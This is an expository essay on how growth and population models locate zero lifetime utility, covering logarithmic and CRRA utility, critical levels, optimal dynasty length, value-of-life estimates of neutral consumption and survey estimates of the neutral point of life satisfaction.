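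Nakano and Nishimura define lifetime utility as ln *c* + α, so subtracting α leaves ln *c*. In their model, a person who consumes 0.8 units contributes −0.22 to the total, as in the opening example. But if α is 1, that person has a lifetime utility of 0.78 and a life worth living. So when the planner in an economic model prefers an empty population to people with *c* below 1, we need to know what zero represents before we can tell whether those people would have had bad lives.

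Maskin suggests one reason why a good life might not count as good enough. Dasgupta calls the timeless choice of a population the "Genesis Problem", and Maskin imagines God the Father making that choice. Parents want their children's lives to be really good, not merely good, so such a chooser might create only people whose lives would be above some critical level. Maskin thinks critical levels make some limited sense for this reason, though he otherwise shares Dasgupta's unfavourable view of them.

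### Utility that is never positive

The logarithm belongs to a family of formulas with *constant relative risk aversion*, in which a number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With the logarithm, θ is 1, and doubling your consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If θ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth from advanced AI against the risk of human extinction, uses values of θ from 0.7 to 2, with a preference for values above 1, in line with most estimates of individuals' risk aversion.

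The simplest formula for the rest of the family is *u* = *c*^(1−θ)/(1−θ). When θ is 2, this is −1/*c*, so utility is −1.25 at a consumption of 0.8, −0.01 at 100, and −0.000001 at a million. Utility rises with consumption but never reaches zero, so every life counts as not worth living and the empty population is always best. The same is true for any θ above 1. Choosing different units doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the utilities by a positive number and leaves them negative.

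This has affected published results. *Assessing the Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion within a canonical endogenous growth set-up* (Boucekkine and Fabbri, 2010) uses this formula without a constant in a model where a planner chooses how fast the population grows. When θ is above 1, the value of the future is negative, and a larger starting population makes it lower unless the planner maximises average utility. If population growth reduces capital per person in the usual proportional way, the planner chooses the lowest growth rate allowed, which means no births because the planner cannot control deaths.

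Boucekkine and Fabbri conclude that the repugnant conclusion cannot occur in this version of the model for realistic values of θ. That is correct but not very reassuring, because no life in the model could count as worth living. They find that the population should grow in some cases with θ above 1, but only when population growth helps the economy. The planner then creates people because they make everyone richer, even though their own utilities are negative. Boucekkine and Fabbri also cite earlier work by Palivos and Yip, who found that with realistic preferences the total view favours a smaller population than the average view does. This reverses what economists had believed since Edgeworth, but it is less surprising given that when utilities are negative, adding people lowers the total.

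### What the added constant does

*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) shows the same problem for people who already exist. The paper examines how much Americans should spend on living longer. In its basic model, lifetime utility is yearly utility multiplied by life expectancy, and utility after death is zero. If yearly utility were −1/*c*, where *c* is yearly consumption, everyone would be better off dying sooner, however rich they were. Someone who consumed 50 units a year would score −1.6 if they lived for 80 years and −0.8 if they lived for 40.

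Hall and Jones therefore add a constant, *b*, so that *u* = *b* + *c*^(1−θ)/(1−θ). They credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing out in 1988 that the *level* of utility matters when we multiply it by life expectancy. When θ is 2, the formula becomes *b* − 1/*c*, and neutral consumption is 1/*b*. If *b* is 1, a life with consumption of 0.8 has a utility of −0.25. If *b* is 2, neutral consumption falls to 0.5 and the same life has a utility of 0.75, so choosing *b* is another way of choosing ν.

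We can't infer *b* from how people save or invest, because adding a constant to utility doesn't change those choices. The constant does affect what they would give up for a longer life, but we can directly infer from this only what makes living longer worthwhile. Benatar would deny that we can also infer which lives are worth starting.

Economists often write the formula as *u* = (*c*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ), because this version approaches the logarithm as θ approaches 1. The −1 shifts utility by a constant, which sets neutral consumption at one unit. When θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/*c* instead of −1/*c*. With 100 units to share, the best population is then 50 people, who each consume 2 units and have a total utility of 25, whereas without the −1 the best population is zero.

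The formula 1 − 1/*c* can approach a utility of 1 but never reach it. Subtracting 1 gives −1/*c*, which measures how far a life falls short of this limit. Leaving out the constant 1 therefore has the same effect as setting the critical level at the highest possible utility, which is the most promising repair of Benatar's argument. A philosopher might defend that as a moral view, but omitting a constant is not an argument for it. Applied year by year, this view also favours early death for everyone, which Benatar rejects.

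A critical level can also serve as the constant. Boucekkine, Fabbri and Gozzi (2011), in *Revisiting the Optimal Population Size Problem under Endogenous Growth*, include critical utility levels and no longer need to restrict θ in advance. Extinction in finite time can still be optimal in their model. If utility is −1/*c*, the critical level must be negative for any life to improve the world.

### Greater risk aversion and larger populations

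Once we fix neutral consumption at one unit, raising θ favours a larger population rather than an empty one, as it did before. If we share R among *n* people, we should add people until each consumes θ^(1/(θ−1)), which gives each life a utility of 1/θ. The table gives the results when R is 100, with the logarithm as the case where θ is 1.

| θ | Best consumption | Utility each | Best population |
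|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.2 | 67 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.1 | 77 |

Dasgupta writes in *Birth and Death* (2016) that this is an instance of something economists have long known. The greater the aversion to risk and inequality, the lower the best standard of living, until it approaches what Henry Sidgwick called the "hedonistic zero". Maskin explains that when utility flattens quickly as consumption rises, consuming much more than the neutral level hardly improves a life but leaves room for far fewer people.

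Dasgupta thinks that Sidgwick misinterpreted the zero, and that this may be why philosophers find the result repugnant. According to Maskin, Dasgupta replied to Parfit that once we have settled where zero is, we should accept that life is good at any standard above it. The formula gives this some support. When θ is 10, no amount of consumption can raise utility above 0.11. People with a utility of 0.1 have lives close to neutral, as does everyone else, but they already have 90% of all the good that consumption could give them.

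Whether θ should come from data on risk is less clear. Maskin points out that the timeless problem involves no uncertainty, and that someone's attitude to gambles need not match how well their life goes. He also thinks aversion to inequality belongs in the rule for combining people's utilities, not in each person's utility. If he is right, a θ estimated from how people invest may be of little use in deciding how many people there should be.

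### Whole lives and single years

So far *u* has mostly been the utility of a whole life at a steady level of consumption. But consumption varies over a life, and economists often apply the formula to each year separately. This is fine as long as we add up the utility of each person's years before judging whether their life was worth living, as Blackorby and colleagues require.

Suppose a thousand farmers each live for sixty years. In fifty-nine of those years they consume three times the neutral level, and in one year of famine they consume half of it. Their combined score for the famine year is −693, which is lower than an empty population's score of zero. But each farmer's lifetime utility is 59 × ln 3 + ln 0.5 = 64.1, so the thousand lives score about 64,100. Never creating the farmers would have prevented the famine year, but also all the good years. Killing them during the famine would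 only take away the good years to come.

The sign of plain logarithmic utility can also depend on the period over which consumption is measured. A person who consumes $500 a year for sixty years consumes $30,000 in a lifetime. In thousands of dollars, plain logarithmic utility is ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the yearly figure and ln 30 = 3.40 for the lifetime figure. Dividing consumption by ν removes this dependence too, provided that ν covers the same period.

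With a critical level, we also have to decide whether to subtract it once per life or once per year. Suppose each year of life is worth 1 unit and the critical level for a whole life is 20. One person who lives for 80 years scores 60, while two people who live for 40 years each score 40 in total. If we instead subtracted 0.25 for each year, both populations would score 60, so dividing the same 80 years between two people would make no difference.

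### Consumption close to zero

As consumption approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Utility is −6.9 at a thousandth of the neutral level and −13.8 at a millionth. In principle, one person who consumes little enough could outweigh any number of happy people. With the logarithm, this requires extremely small consumption, but with 1 − 1/*c*, consumption doesn't have to fall nearly as far. Someone at a hundredth of the neutral level has a utility of −99, which cancels out the combined utility of 198 people who consume twice the neutral level. But unless the neutral level were very high, nobody could live for long on a hundredth of it, so these large negative utilities come from applying the formula to lives that no one could lead.

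Using ln(1 + *c*) instead of ln *c* avoids negative utilities, so no life is below neutral. The formula gives zero when consumption is zero and almost the same value as ln *c* for the rich, but it completely changes which population is best. With 100 units to share, total utility is 48.4 for 37 people and 95.3 for a thousand, and it keeps rising towards 100 as we add more people. With the square root of *c*, the best population is also as large as possible. The table compares these formulas with the earlier ones.

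| Utility | At a consumption of 0.8 | Best population when R is 100 | When nobody is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln *c* | −0.22 | 37 | R below 1 |
| 1 − 1/*c* | −0.25 | 50 | R below 1 |
| −1/*c* | −1.25 | 0 | Always |
| ln(1 + *c*) | 0.59 | As many as possible | Never |
| √*c* | 0.89 | As many as possible | Never |

A better approach is to keep the formula and apply it only to levels of consumption that people can survive on. *The Economics of p(doom)* does this by dividing consumption by the minimum needed to stay alive, which also makes the units irrelevant. Anyone below the minimum dies, and utility after death is zero, so nobody alive has negative utility. This is convenient when comparing growth with extinction, because negative utilities would make extinction an improvement.

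But dividing by the survival minimum also assumes that a life with barely enough to survive is neutral. If such a life is already good, the neutral level ν is below the survival minimum, and on the total view low consumption could never make the empty population best. If such a life is bad, people can survive for years below ν, and the empty population would be best if nobody in any possible population could consume more than ν.

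## Growth models that choose how many generations live

A model that shares out a fixed stock of resources can show how many people should live, but not when. People live one generation after another, and each generation can invest some of its resources for the next. In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, which Nakano and Nishimura first posted in 2024 and have since revised, a planner chooses both how much each generation consumes and how many generations live. Most growth models assume that the economy goes on forever. Nakano and Nishimura object that, in a stagnant economy, this assumption can commit us to an endless succession of miserable lives.

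In their model, one generation lives at a time and all generations are the same size. Each generation inherits capital of *k* per person and uses it to produce *Ak*^η, where *A* is productivity. The exponent η is the *output elasticity of capital*, roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. The generation consumes part of this output and leaves the rest as capital for the next. The inherited capital wears out completely, and the last generation leaves nothing.

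The planner holds a critical-level view. Since a life with consumption *c* has a utility of ln *c* + α, subtracting the critical level α leaves ln *c*. If we number the generations from 0 to *N*, the score for each place in a generation is

V = ln *c*₀ + ln *c*₁ + … + ln *c*_N.

The critical level no longer appears separately because it is now part of the unit of consumption. One unit is what a person consumes if their life is exactly at the critical level. A starting capital of 150 is therefore enough to support 150 such lives, and if the critical level were raised, the same capital would equal fewer units.

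### Fifty-five generations

The simplest case has no growth and no discounting. Both *A* and η are 1, so whatever one generation leaves, the next inherits unchanged, and the planner gives every generation equal weight. With a starting capital of 150, the best plan for any given number of generations is to share it equally, which gives

V = (*N* + 1) ln(150/(*N* + 1)).

This has the same form as the score for sharing a fixed amount among *n* people, so the best number of generations is 150/*e*, or about 55.18. Since the first generation is number 0, the best last period is about 54, which gives 55 generations.

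| Generations | Consumption each | Contribution each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5.01 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 15 | 2.71 | 27.1 |
| 55 | 2.73 | 1.00 | 55.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.75 | −0.29 | −57.5 |
| Endless | Falls towards 0 | Falls without limit | −∞ |

An endless dynasty scores minus infinity however the planner divides the capital, because at most 150 generations can have one unit or more, and the infinitely many others must live on amounts that shrink towards zero.

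Nakano and Nishimura point out that generations here take the place of people in the static problem. The length of the best plan depends on keeping generations the same size. If each generation contains 1,000 people, the best plan creates 55,000 lives. The sum doesn't depend on when those people live, so 5,500 generations of ten people would score the same. A planner who could choose the size of each generation could therefore make history last a hundred times longer without changing the score.

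The best outcome in this case is a limited number of lives. The model doesn't include an empty world, since its shortest dynasty has one generation. If we add an empty world with a score of zero, it ranks first only if the starting capital is less than one unit per person.

### When a dynasty should never end

Once capital is productive, an endless dynasty no longer has to run out of resources. Without discounting, whether it should go on for ever depends on a combination of productivity and the elasticity of capital:

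*B* = *A*η^η(1 − η)^(1−η).

If *B* is greater than 1, an endless dynasty scores plus infinity. If *B* is less than 1, it scores minus infinity, and the best dynasty is finite. If *B* is exactly 1, later generations approach one unit of consumption and add almost nothing, so extending the dynasty beyond a certain point hardly changes its score.

The formula has a simple meaning. The most that every generation could consume for ever is *B*^(1/(1−η)), which is above one unit exactly when *B* is above 1. So an endless dynasty is best if the economy can permanently keep people above the critical level. Nakano and Nishimura compare two economies that both have a productivity of 1.05 and a starting capital of 150:

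| Elasticity η | *B* | Capital in the long run | Consumption in the long run | Best dynasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 1.002 | 163 | 1.32 | Endless |
| 0.991 | 0.997 | 83 | 0.75 | Ends with generation 117 |

A difference of only 0.001 separates a dynasty that should never end from one that should end after 118 generations. The long-run figures implied by the model's equations help explain why. The second economy can maintain only about half as much capital, which leaves its people below the threshold.

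The extreme sensitivity comes from an elasticity so close to 1. At 0.992, raising productivity by 1% makes long-run consumption about 3.5 times as high. Nakano and Nishimura (2016), in *Optimal Population in a Finite Horizon*, use an elasticity of 0.3, at which the same improvement would raise long-run consumption in this model by only 1.4%. The general condition doesn't depend on these unusual numbers, but the figure of 118 generations deserves little weight.

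The planner also has to know productivity in advance and expect it never to change. In the economy with an elasticity of 0.991, a permanent improvement of 0.3% would make an endless dynasty best. A planner who thought such an improvement possible would have a good reason to wait, because the planner can end the dynasty later but can't restart it. Without discounting, even a small chance of an endless dynasty above the threshold has infinite expected value, provided the planner can still stop if the improvement never comes.

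Changing the critical level can reverse either verdict even if the economies stay the same. If we lower the level by 0.3, the economy that should have ended can support an endless dynasty above it, and if we raise the level by 0.3, the economy that should have gone on forever no longer can.

### Ending while life is still good

Nakano and Nishimura call the decision to stop an "altruistic termination", because it prevents people from being born into lives below the critical level. This is a fair description of why a finite dynasty is better than an endless one when *B* is less than 1, but it doesn't explain the planner's choice of when to stop.

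In the case without growth, a hundred generations could each have consumed 1.5 units, well above the threshold. The planner stops after 55 because each additional generation leaves less for the others, which, with logarithmic utility, lowers their combined utility by about 1 unit. A generation consuming 1.5 units would exceed the critical level by only 0.41, which doesn't make up for that loss. A 56th generation that arrived after the planned end would have nothing to live on, but only because the first 55 had used up the capital under the plan.

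Discounting makes this even clearer. In another of Nakano and Nishimura's cases, η is 1, each generation counts for 0.8% less than the one before, and capital earns a return of about 0.8%, just enough to offset the discount. The dynasty could keep its capital at 150 and let every generation consume 1.21 units for ever. The planner instead runs the capital down over 74 generations, who consume 2.70 units each. This plan has a discounted score of 55.6, compared with 23.8 for continuing for ever.

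Nobody in that endless dynasty would have fallen below the critical level. If the planner had given all generations equal weight, it would have scored infinity. The planner ends it because the people who would have lived later count for less, which is hard to describe as altruism towards them. (If the return rises to 1%, the best dynasty has 96 generations, and at 1.2% it is endless.)

The planner also sometimes creates people who live below the critical level. When production is proportional to capital, the first generation of an endless dynasty consumes a share of output equal to the discount rate. Suppose the return is 1.2% and the discount rate is 0.1% per generation. An endless dynasty is then best, but the first generation consumes 0.15 units, and about 170 generations live below the critical level before growth lifts their descendants above it. Nakano and Nishimura allow only consumption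 above the neutral level, but the plan is permissible if α is 2, because the neutral level is then 0.14.

They acknowledge that a promising future can require the "ultimate sacrifice" from people alive now. They see an asymmetry between this sacrifice and the mercy of ending a dynasty with poor prospects. But both conclusions follow from adding up contributions, and the planner will accept low scores for some people whenever others gain enough.

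Preventing lives below the critical level is also different from preventing suffering. If α is 1, a neutral life requires only 0.37 units. In the case without growth, a planner following the total view would then choose 150 generations consuming one unit each, with a lifetime utility of 1. A planner following the critical-level view would still choose 55. The 95 generations left out would have had lives worth living, so the second planner has not spared them bad lives. Someone may still think 55 better-off generations preferable, but they need an argument for the critical level that doesn't rest on economic data about consumption.

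Nakano and Nishimura suggest that low birth rates in rich countries might be altruistic termination, if people expect their descendants to have lives barely worth living. Their model gives no evidence that parents expect this. It describes a planner who decides the entire future at the start. In the case without growth, the planner ends the dynasty while its last members still consume 2.7 times what a life at the critical level requires. Even if we accept the planner's ranking, it leaves out other moral objections to extinction.

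### Ending at once

In an appendix, Nakano and Nishimura replace the logarithm with a more general formula in which θ measures risk aversion. They consider only values of θ between 0 and 1 because, they say, utility is negative everywhere when θ is above 1, so ending at once is optimal. No other result in the paper favours having no further people from the start.

But the formula they use is (*c*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ) − α, and when θ is above 1, it is negative at every level of consumption only if α is at least 1/(θ−1). When θ is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/*c* − α, so if α is 0.5, anyone who consumes more than 2 units makes a positive contribution. With 150 units to share and no growth or discounting, the best dynasty then has 37 or 38 generations, each consuming about 4 units. Ending at once is best only if the critical level α is at least as high as the greatest utility that consumption could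 provide, or if one inadvertently makes every contribution negative by leaving out the constant 1/(θ−1).

For θ between 0 and 1, the appendix derives how well off the last generation must be if a finite dynasty is best. If θ is 0.5 and α is 1, a life reaches the critical level at 2.25 units of consumption, and the last generation consumes 9 units. So here too the planner ends the dynasty well before consumption falls to the critical level.

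Nakano and Nishimura derive a condition that a best stopping time must meet, but they don't show that one always exists, so their conclusion that a finite best length exists robustly under these formulas goes too far. With θ at 0.5, a return on capital of 5% and a discount rate of 2%, the score eventually rises without limit as the dynasty gets longer, so no finite length is best.

### Choosing the size of the population

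Other growth models have an endless future and let the planner choose how fast the population grows. In *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, Renström and Spataro set a maximum growth rate for biological reasons and a minimum because some births are accidental and the planner may not eliminate anyone. The planner therefore can't empty the world all at once, however badly people fare.

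They also assume that someone who consumes nothing has a neutral life. Anyone who consumes anything then has a life worth living, and spreading resources more thinly always raises the total, as it did with the square-root formula. On the total view, the fastest possible growth is therefore always best in their model.

A positive critical level can stop this. In the long run, if the best growth rate lies between the two limits, it satisfies

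*u* − α = *u*′ × (*c* − *w*),

where *u*′ is the value of a little extra consumption and *w* is what an additional person adds to output by working. If newcomers consume more than they produce, their utility must exceed the critical level by enough to cover the cost to everyone else. If they produce more than they consume, the planner may welcome them even if their utility is below α. Nakano and Nishimura's planner makes a similar trade-off, except that later generations can't send anything back to earlier ones.

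If the critical level is too high, population growth stays at its minimum. If that minimum is negative, the population shrinks towards zero without reaching it, because the model allows fractions of a person.

In *Population Growth*, Renström and Spataro worry that a society with a fixed critical level might die out after a few hard generations, so they let the critical level rise and fall with the parents' utility. In their numerical example, the critical level is 0.01 plus a fifth of the parents' utility. In the long run, people in this example consume 0.31 units and have a utility of about 0.17, well above the critical level of about 0.04, and the population grows by 10% per generation.

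They then consider a population that has shrunk to its last indivisible unit, such as one person or household. The planner must choose between continuing with that unit, which scores more than zero, and having nobody, which scores zero. Since utility on the best path exceeds the critical level, they conclude that "society will not choose to vanish".

A shrinking population would also change what is possible in Nakano and Nishimura's economy with an elasticity of 0.991. That economy can't keep people above the threshold forever if every generation is the same size. But if each generation were 1% smaller than the last, capital could stay at 150 per person and everyone could consume about 2.06 units. A population of a million would take nearly 1,400 generations to shrink to one person. This may not be the plan with the highest score, but it shows that the choice between an early end and endless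 misery depends partly on assuming that the population can't decline.

In their 2016 paper, Nakano and Nishimura let the planner choose the size of each generation. People use up a limited stock of energy but also discover how to use it more efficiently. One planner adds up utilities, while another wants the worst-off generation to do as well as possible. The dynasty ends when the energy runs out, and Nakano and Nishimura leave out any smaller population that might live on hydroelectric and wind power afterwards. Under their utility formula, with risk aversion set at 0.4, no life has negative utility, so the dynasty doesn't end because later lives are judged to be bad.

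Dasgupta's calibrated models lend some support to the charge that the total view favours vast, poor populations. In *Utilitarianism versus the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist Juan Carlos Córdoba (2023) defends the total view by showing that other plausible assumptions reverse the result, so that it can favour a small and wealthy society. This could happen because raising children uses resources. Suppose utility is the square root of consumption, there are 100 units to share, and raising each person uses 5 units before they consume anything. The best population is then ten people who consume 5 units each, because raising more people would use up so much that total utility would fall.

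The best population in such a model may be small, but it isn't zero. Nakano and Nishimura cite Córdoba's paper as an example of the common assumption that neutral consumption is close to zero, which makes the utility of existing always positive. On the total view, any population then scores higher than an empty one. The assumption rules out an empty optimum in advance, just as a formula that always makes the utility of existing negative guarantees one.

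Ruling out negative utility also makes Renström and Spataro's flexible critical level look safer than it is. If utility could be negative, parents with a utility of −1 would have a critical level of 0.01 − 0.2 = −0.19 for their children. Adding a child with a utility of −0.1 would then count as an improvement, even though the child's life would not be worth living.

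## Where the zero of lifetime utility lies

Whether an empty population can rank first in a growth model depends largely on the level of neutral consumption. Economists' evidence about this level comes mainly from the pay people accept for a risk of death and from surveys about how bad a life must be before it is no better than being dead.

### Inferring the constant from risks of death

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in return for $740. On average one of them dies, and together they receive $7.4 million, which economists call the *value of a statistical life*. If a worker is only just willing to take the job, the extra consumption must just make up for the small chance of losing the rest of their life. So we can infer from the pay how much utility they expect from their remaining years, compared with the utility of a little more consumption.

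Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, use the figure of $7.4 million, in 2006 dollars, which they take from the US Environmental Protection Agency. They assume that the utility of a year is *u* = *b* + ln *c*, that being dead has a utility of zero, and that one unit of consumption is what the average American consumed in 2006. We can find the constant *b* as follows:

1. A middle-aged American in 2006 had about 40 years left, so each year was worth $7.4 million ÷ 40 = $185,000.
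2. Consumption per person was $38,000, including what the government provided. A year of life was therefore worth 185,000 ÷ 38,000 = 4.87 years of consumption.
3. Because 1% more consumption adds about 0.01 to logarithmic utility, a year worth 4.87 years of consumption has a utility of 4.87. Since ln 1 is zero, *b* is 4.87.
4. A year is neutral when ln *c* = −4.87, which means consuming 0.77% of what the average American did.

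Adhami and colleagues stop at the third step because they want to measure growth. The fourth step gives a neutral consumption level of about $290 a year in 2006 dollars, or 80 cents a day.

They use the constant to decide how much population growth should count on the total view. Across 101 countries between 1960 and 2019, a year of life was worth 2.7 years of consumption on average, so a 1% rise in population counted for as much as a 2.7% rise in consumption per person. In a country below neutral consumption, population growth would count as a loss under the same formula.

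Two earlier estimates come from attempts to include life expectancy in comparisons between countries. Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares (2005) calculated that a person with an annual income of $353, in 1996 international dollars (which adjust for price differences between countries), would be indifferent between being alive and being dead. Average income in 1960 was $1,470 in sub-Saharan Africa and $892 in South Asia, according to figures from their article reproduced in Elías's lecture slides, *La Salud como Capital Humano*. Even the poorest regions were therefore well above neutral on average.

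Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, who also co-wrote *Population and Welfare*, made a similar calculation in *Beyond GDP?* (2016). They chose the constant so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million in 2007 prices, which made the constant 5.00. Neutral consumption is then 0.67% of the American average for someone who doesn't work. Their formula also counts the loss of leisure, so neutral consumption is slightly higher for someone who works.

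| | Value placed on life | Neutral level per year | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker, Philipson and Soares | 2.9 years of consumption for each year of life | $353 | 1996 international dollars |
| Jones and Klenow | $6 million for a 40-year-old's remaining life | About $260 without work | 2007 US dollars |
| Adhami and colleagues | $7.4 million for a statistical life | About $290 | 2006 US dollars |

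### How easily the estimates move

These figures look reassuringly close, but small changes in the assumptions have enormous effects. With logarithmic utility, each additional $1.52 million in the value of a statistical life raises the constant by 1 and divides neutral consumption by 2.72. If we keep everything else in Adhami and colleagues' calculation the same, we get:

| Value of a statistical life | Value of a year, in years of consumption | Neutral consumption per year |
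|---|---|---|
| $3.7 million | 2.43 | $3,330 |
| $7.4 million | 4.87 | $290 |
| $11.1 million | 7.30 | $26 |

Economists' estimates of the value of a statistical life differ by similar amounts. Adhami and colleagues cite US Department of Transportation guidance that recommends considering values from $4 million to $10 million for 2001. The neutral income estimated by Becker and his colleagues is just as sensitive. Halving the value they place on life raises it from $353 to about $4,800, while increasing that value by half lowers it to about $1.

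The shape of the utility function matters as much. We can keep the value of a statistical life at $7.4 million and vary only θ, the measure of risk aversion:

| θ | Neutral consumption per year |
|---|---|
| 2/3 | None, since every life is above neutral |
| 1 | $290 |
| 2 | $6,470 |

Becker and his colleagues used a θ of 0.8 and valued a year of life at only 2.9 years of consumption. If they had combined their θ with the 4.87 of Adhami and colleagues, their neutral income would have been less than a cent. If they had kept their own value of life and used logarithmic utility, it would have been about $1,500. So $353 and $290 are close only because two differences happen to cancel out, and their agreement is little reason to trust either.

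The data come from people who consume tens of thousands of dollars a year. Their choices show fairly directly how much they value life at that standard of living. To find the neutral level, we have to extend a curve from that level of consumption down to about 1% of it, and the answer depends mostly on which curve we choose.

Adhami and colleagues run into this problem when they test their results. With θ at 2, a year of life in 1960 has a negative value in 84 of their 101 countries. With logarithmic utility and half the usual value of a statistical life, it is negative in 67. Taken literally, these results would imply, on the total view, that most countries in 1960 would have been better with fewer people, as long as this did not make the others poorer.

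They reject the negative values for θ = 2 because these are hard to reconcile with what people in poorer countries seem willing to pay for safety. In both tests they let θ rise with consumption, and choose the rate of increase so that a year of life is worth exactly zero at the lowest consumption in their sample. The lowest was Zimbabwe's in 1995, which was 0.97% of American consumption in 2006, or about $370 a year. This is a reasonable way to check whether population growth still matters for welfare, but it can't show whether any country was below neutral, because it assumes that none was.

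Evidence from poor countries is mixed, and more estimates would help. Adhami and colleagues mention a Kenyan study that found a very low value of a statistical life, consistent with the value of life falling faster than income. The low value might mean that poor Kenyans' lives are closer to neutral than the usual formulas imply, or that people who need their money for food can't spend much on avoiding risks. But a review of more than 40 studies found that the value of life usually falls more slowly than income.

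The constant can also differ between people for rather arbitrary reasons. In the *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare* (2025), Adhami and colleagues value a year of life at $185,000 for both adults and children. Since children consume less, this gives them a higher constant, 5.87, and a neutral consumption of only about $110 a year. The low figure follows from the equal dollar value, not from observing children's choices about risk.

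Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer the growth of lifetime utility from the growth in the value of a statistical life, interest rates and people's patience, rather than committing to a single formula. They find that lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional formulas suggest that it roughly doubled. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. Their method also assumes that being dead has a value of zero, since a fivefold rise is meaningful only relative to a fixed zero.

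### Asking people where zero is

Surveys avoid the long extrapolation because researchers can ask directly about bad lives. Most use a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 to estimate the *neutral point*, the score at which life is neither good nor bad. Dupret and Plant (2026) collected the results below in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, converting some from a scale of 0 to 100.

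| What researchers asked about | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 |
| Trading length of life against quality | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
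| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35 people, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 |
| The minimum acceptable level for living an extra year | 101 people, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The figures of 1.26 and 5.30 both come from the same pilot study, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, so nationality or the scale is unlikely to explain the difference. People apparently think someone can be quite dissatisfied with life and still have good reason to go on living. The researchers regard the pilot as a test of feasibility, not a source of definitive answers.

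Dupret and Plant report an average of 2.82, or 2.58 when larger samples get more weight. These averages are weak evidence because they combine answers to different questions. The weighted average also depends almost entirely on the survey in Brazil, China and the UK, whose two results receive 88% of the weight. Without the two highest results, which concern dissatisfaction and acceptability, the rest range from 0.56 to 2.54 and have an unweighted average of 1.87.

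That is close to the value of 2 in the UK Treasury's guidance on policy appraisal. But the Treasury took that value from the study of 75 people, which Dupret and Plant discourage others from relying on because the sample is small and the paper is not available anywhere.

Much larger surveys could settle what the public thinks, if researchers could agree on the wording. The German Socio-Economic Panel (2022) asked people at what score they would consider their own life in general "not worth living", without mentioning death. If someone answers 2, the neutral point could be 2 or slightly higher, since a neutral life is just good enough not to fit that description.

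Another approach combines satisfaction scores with risks of death. In one scenario from *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people imagine being a policymaker in a society where everyone's life satisfaction is 2. Policy A leaves everyone at 2, while Policy B raises most people to 4 but kills the rest. People who prefer A choose again with B's death rate set at 1 in 100.

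If satisfaction measures wellbeing and the neutral point is 0, B has the higher expected value at any death rate below 50%. If the neutral point is 2, the people at 2 lose nothing by dying, and B is better as long as anybody survives. So someone who rejects B at a death rate of 1 in 100 can't just be adding up wellbeing above a neutral point of 0 or 2. They may think that rising from 2 to 4 is hardly an improvement, but it seems more likely that they object to a policymaker killing people. We can't infer the neutral point from such a choice without separating these motives.

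### What the scale is measuring

Dupret and Plant doubt that surveys alone can settle where the neutral point lies. If wellbeing is happiness, and 5 on a happiness scale means being neither happy nor unhappy, then 5 is the natural neutral point. But if wellbeing is being satisfied with your life by your own standards, you may be the one who decides which score makes your life worth continuing. The neutral point could then differ from person to person.

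They also suggest how answers near 2 might fit with a neutral point of 5 for happiness. People may think that someone who scores 2 for satisfaction would be about equally happy and unhappy. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for both scores.

Dupret and Plant see problems with both ends of the plausible range for the neutral point. If it is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can give a score below 0. If it is 5, extending the lives of many people around the world would be bad for them, so Dupret and Plant consider 5 arguably too high. They admit that choosing a point in between lacks a theoretical justification.

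The objection to 0 is convincing, but the objection to 5 will convince only someone who is already confident that most people who score 3 or 4 have lives worth living. That confidence may be justified, but we can't cite the resulting neutral point as independent evidence that their lives are good.

### How many people are below zero

The *World Happiness Report 2025* gives national averages from Gallup polls taken from 2022 to 2024. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The table shows how far three countries' averages are above or below each neutral point.

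| | Average score | Neutral point of 0 | Neutral point of 2 | Neutral point of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7.7 | +7.7 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| India | 4.4 | +4.4 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Afghanistan | 1.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | −3.6 |

Finland had the highest average in the world and Afghanistan the lowest. Moving the neutral point from 2 to 5 puts the average Indian below zero, and India has more than a sixth of the world's people.

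We can't infer the share of people below zero from national averages, since many Indians score above 5 and some Finns score below it. An invented group of 100 people, in which 5 answer 1, 25 answer 4 and 70 answer 7, shows how the share can change.

| Neutral point | People below it | Total above the neutral point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 595 |
| 2 | 5 | 395 |
| 5 | 30 | 95 |
| 6.05 | 30 | −10 |

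If the neutral point is 0, nobody can fall below it, whatever their life is like. If it is 5, nearly a third of the group are below it, but the total is still positive, so on the total view this year of their lives is better than nothing. The total turns negative only if the neutral point is above the average score of 5.95. The highest survey result, 6.05, is just above that, but respondents were describing what they considered acceptable, and a life can be less than acceptable and still be better than no life.

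### Dying and never existing

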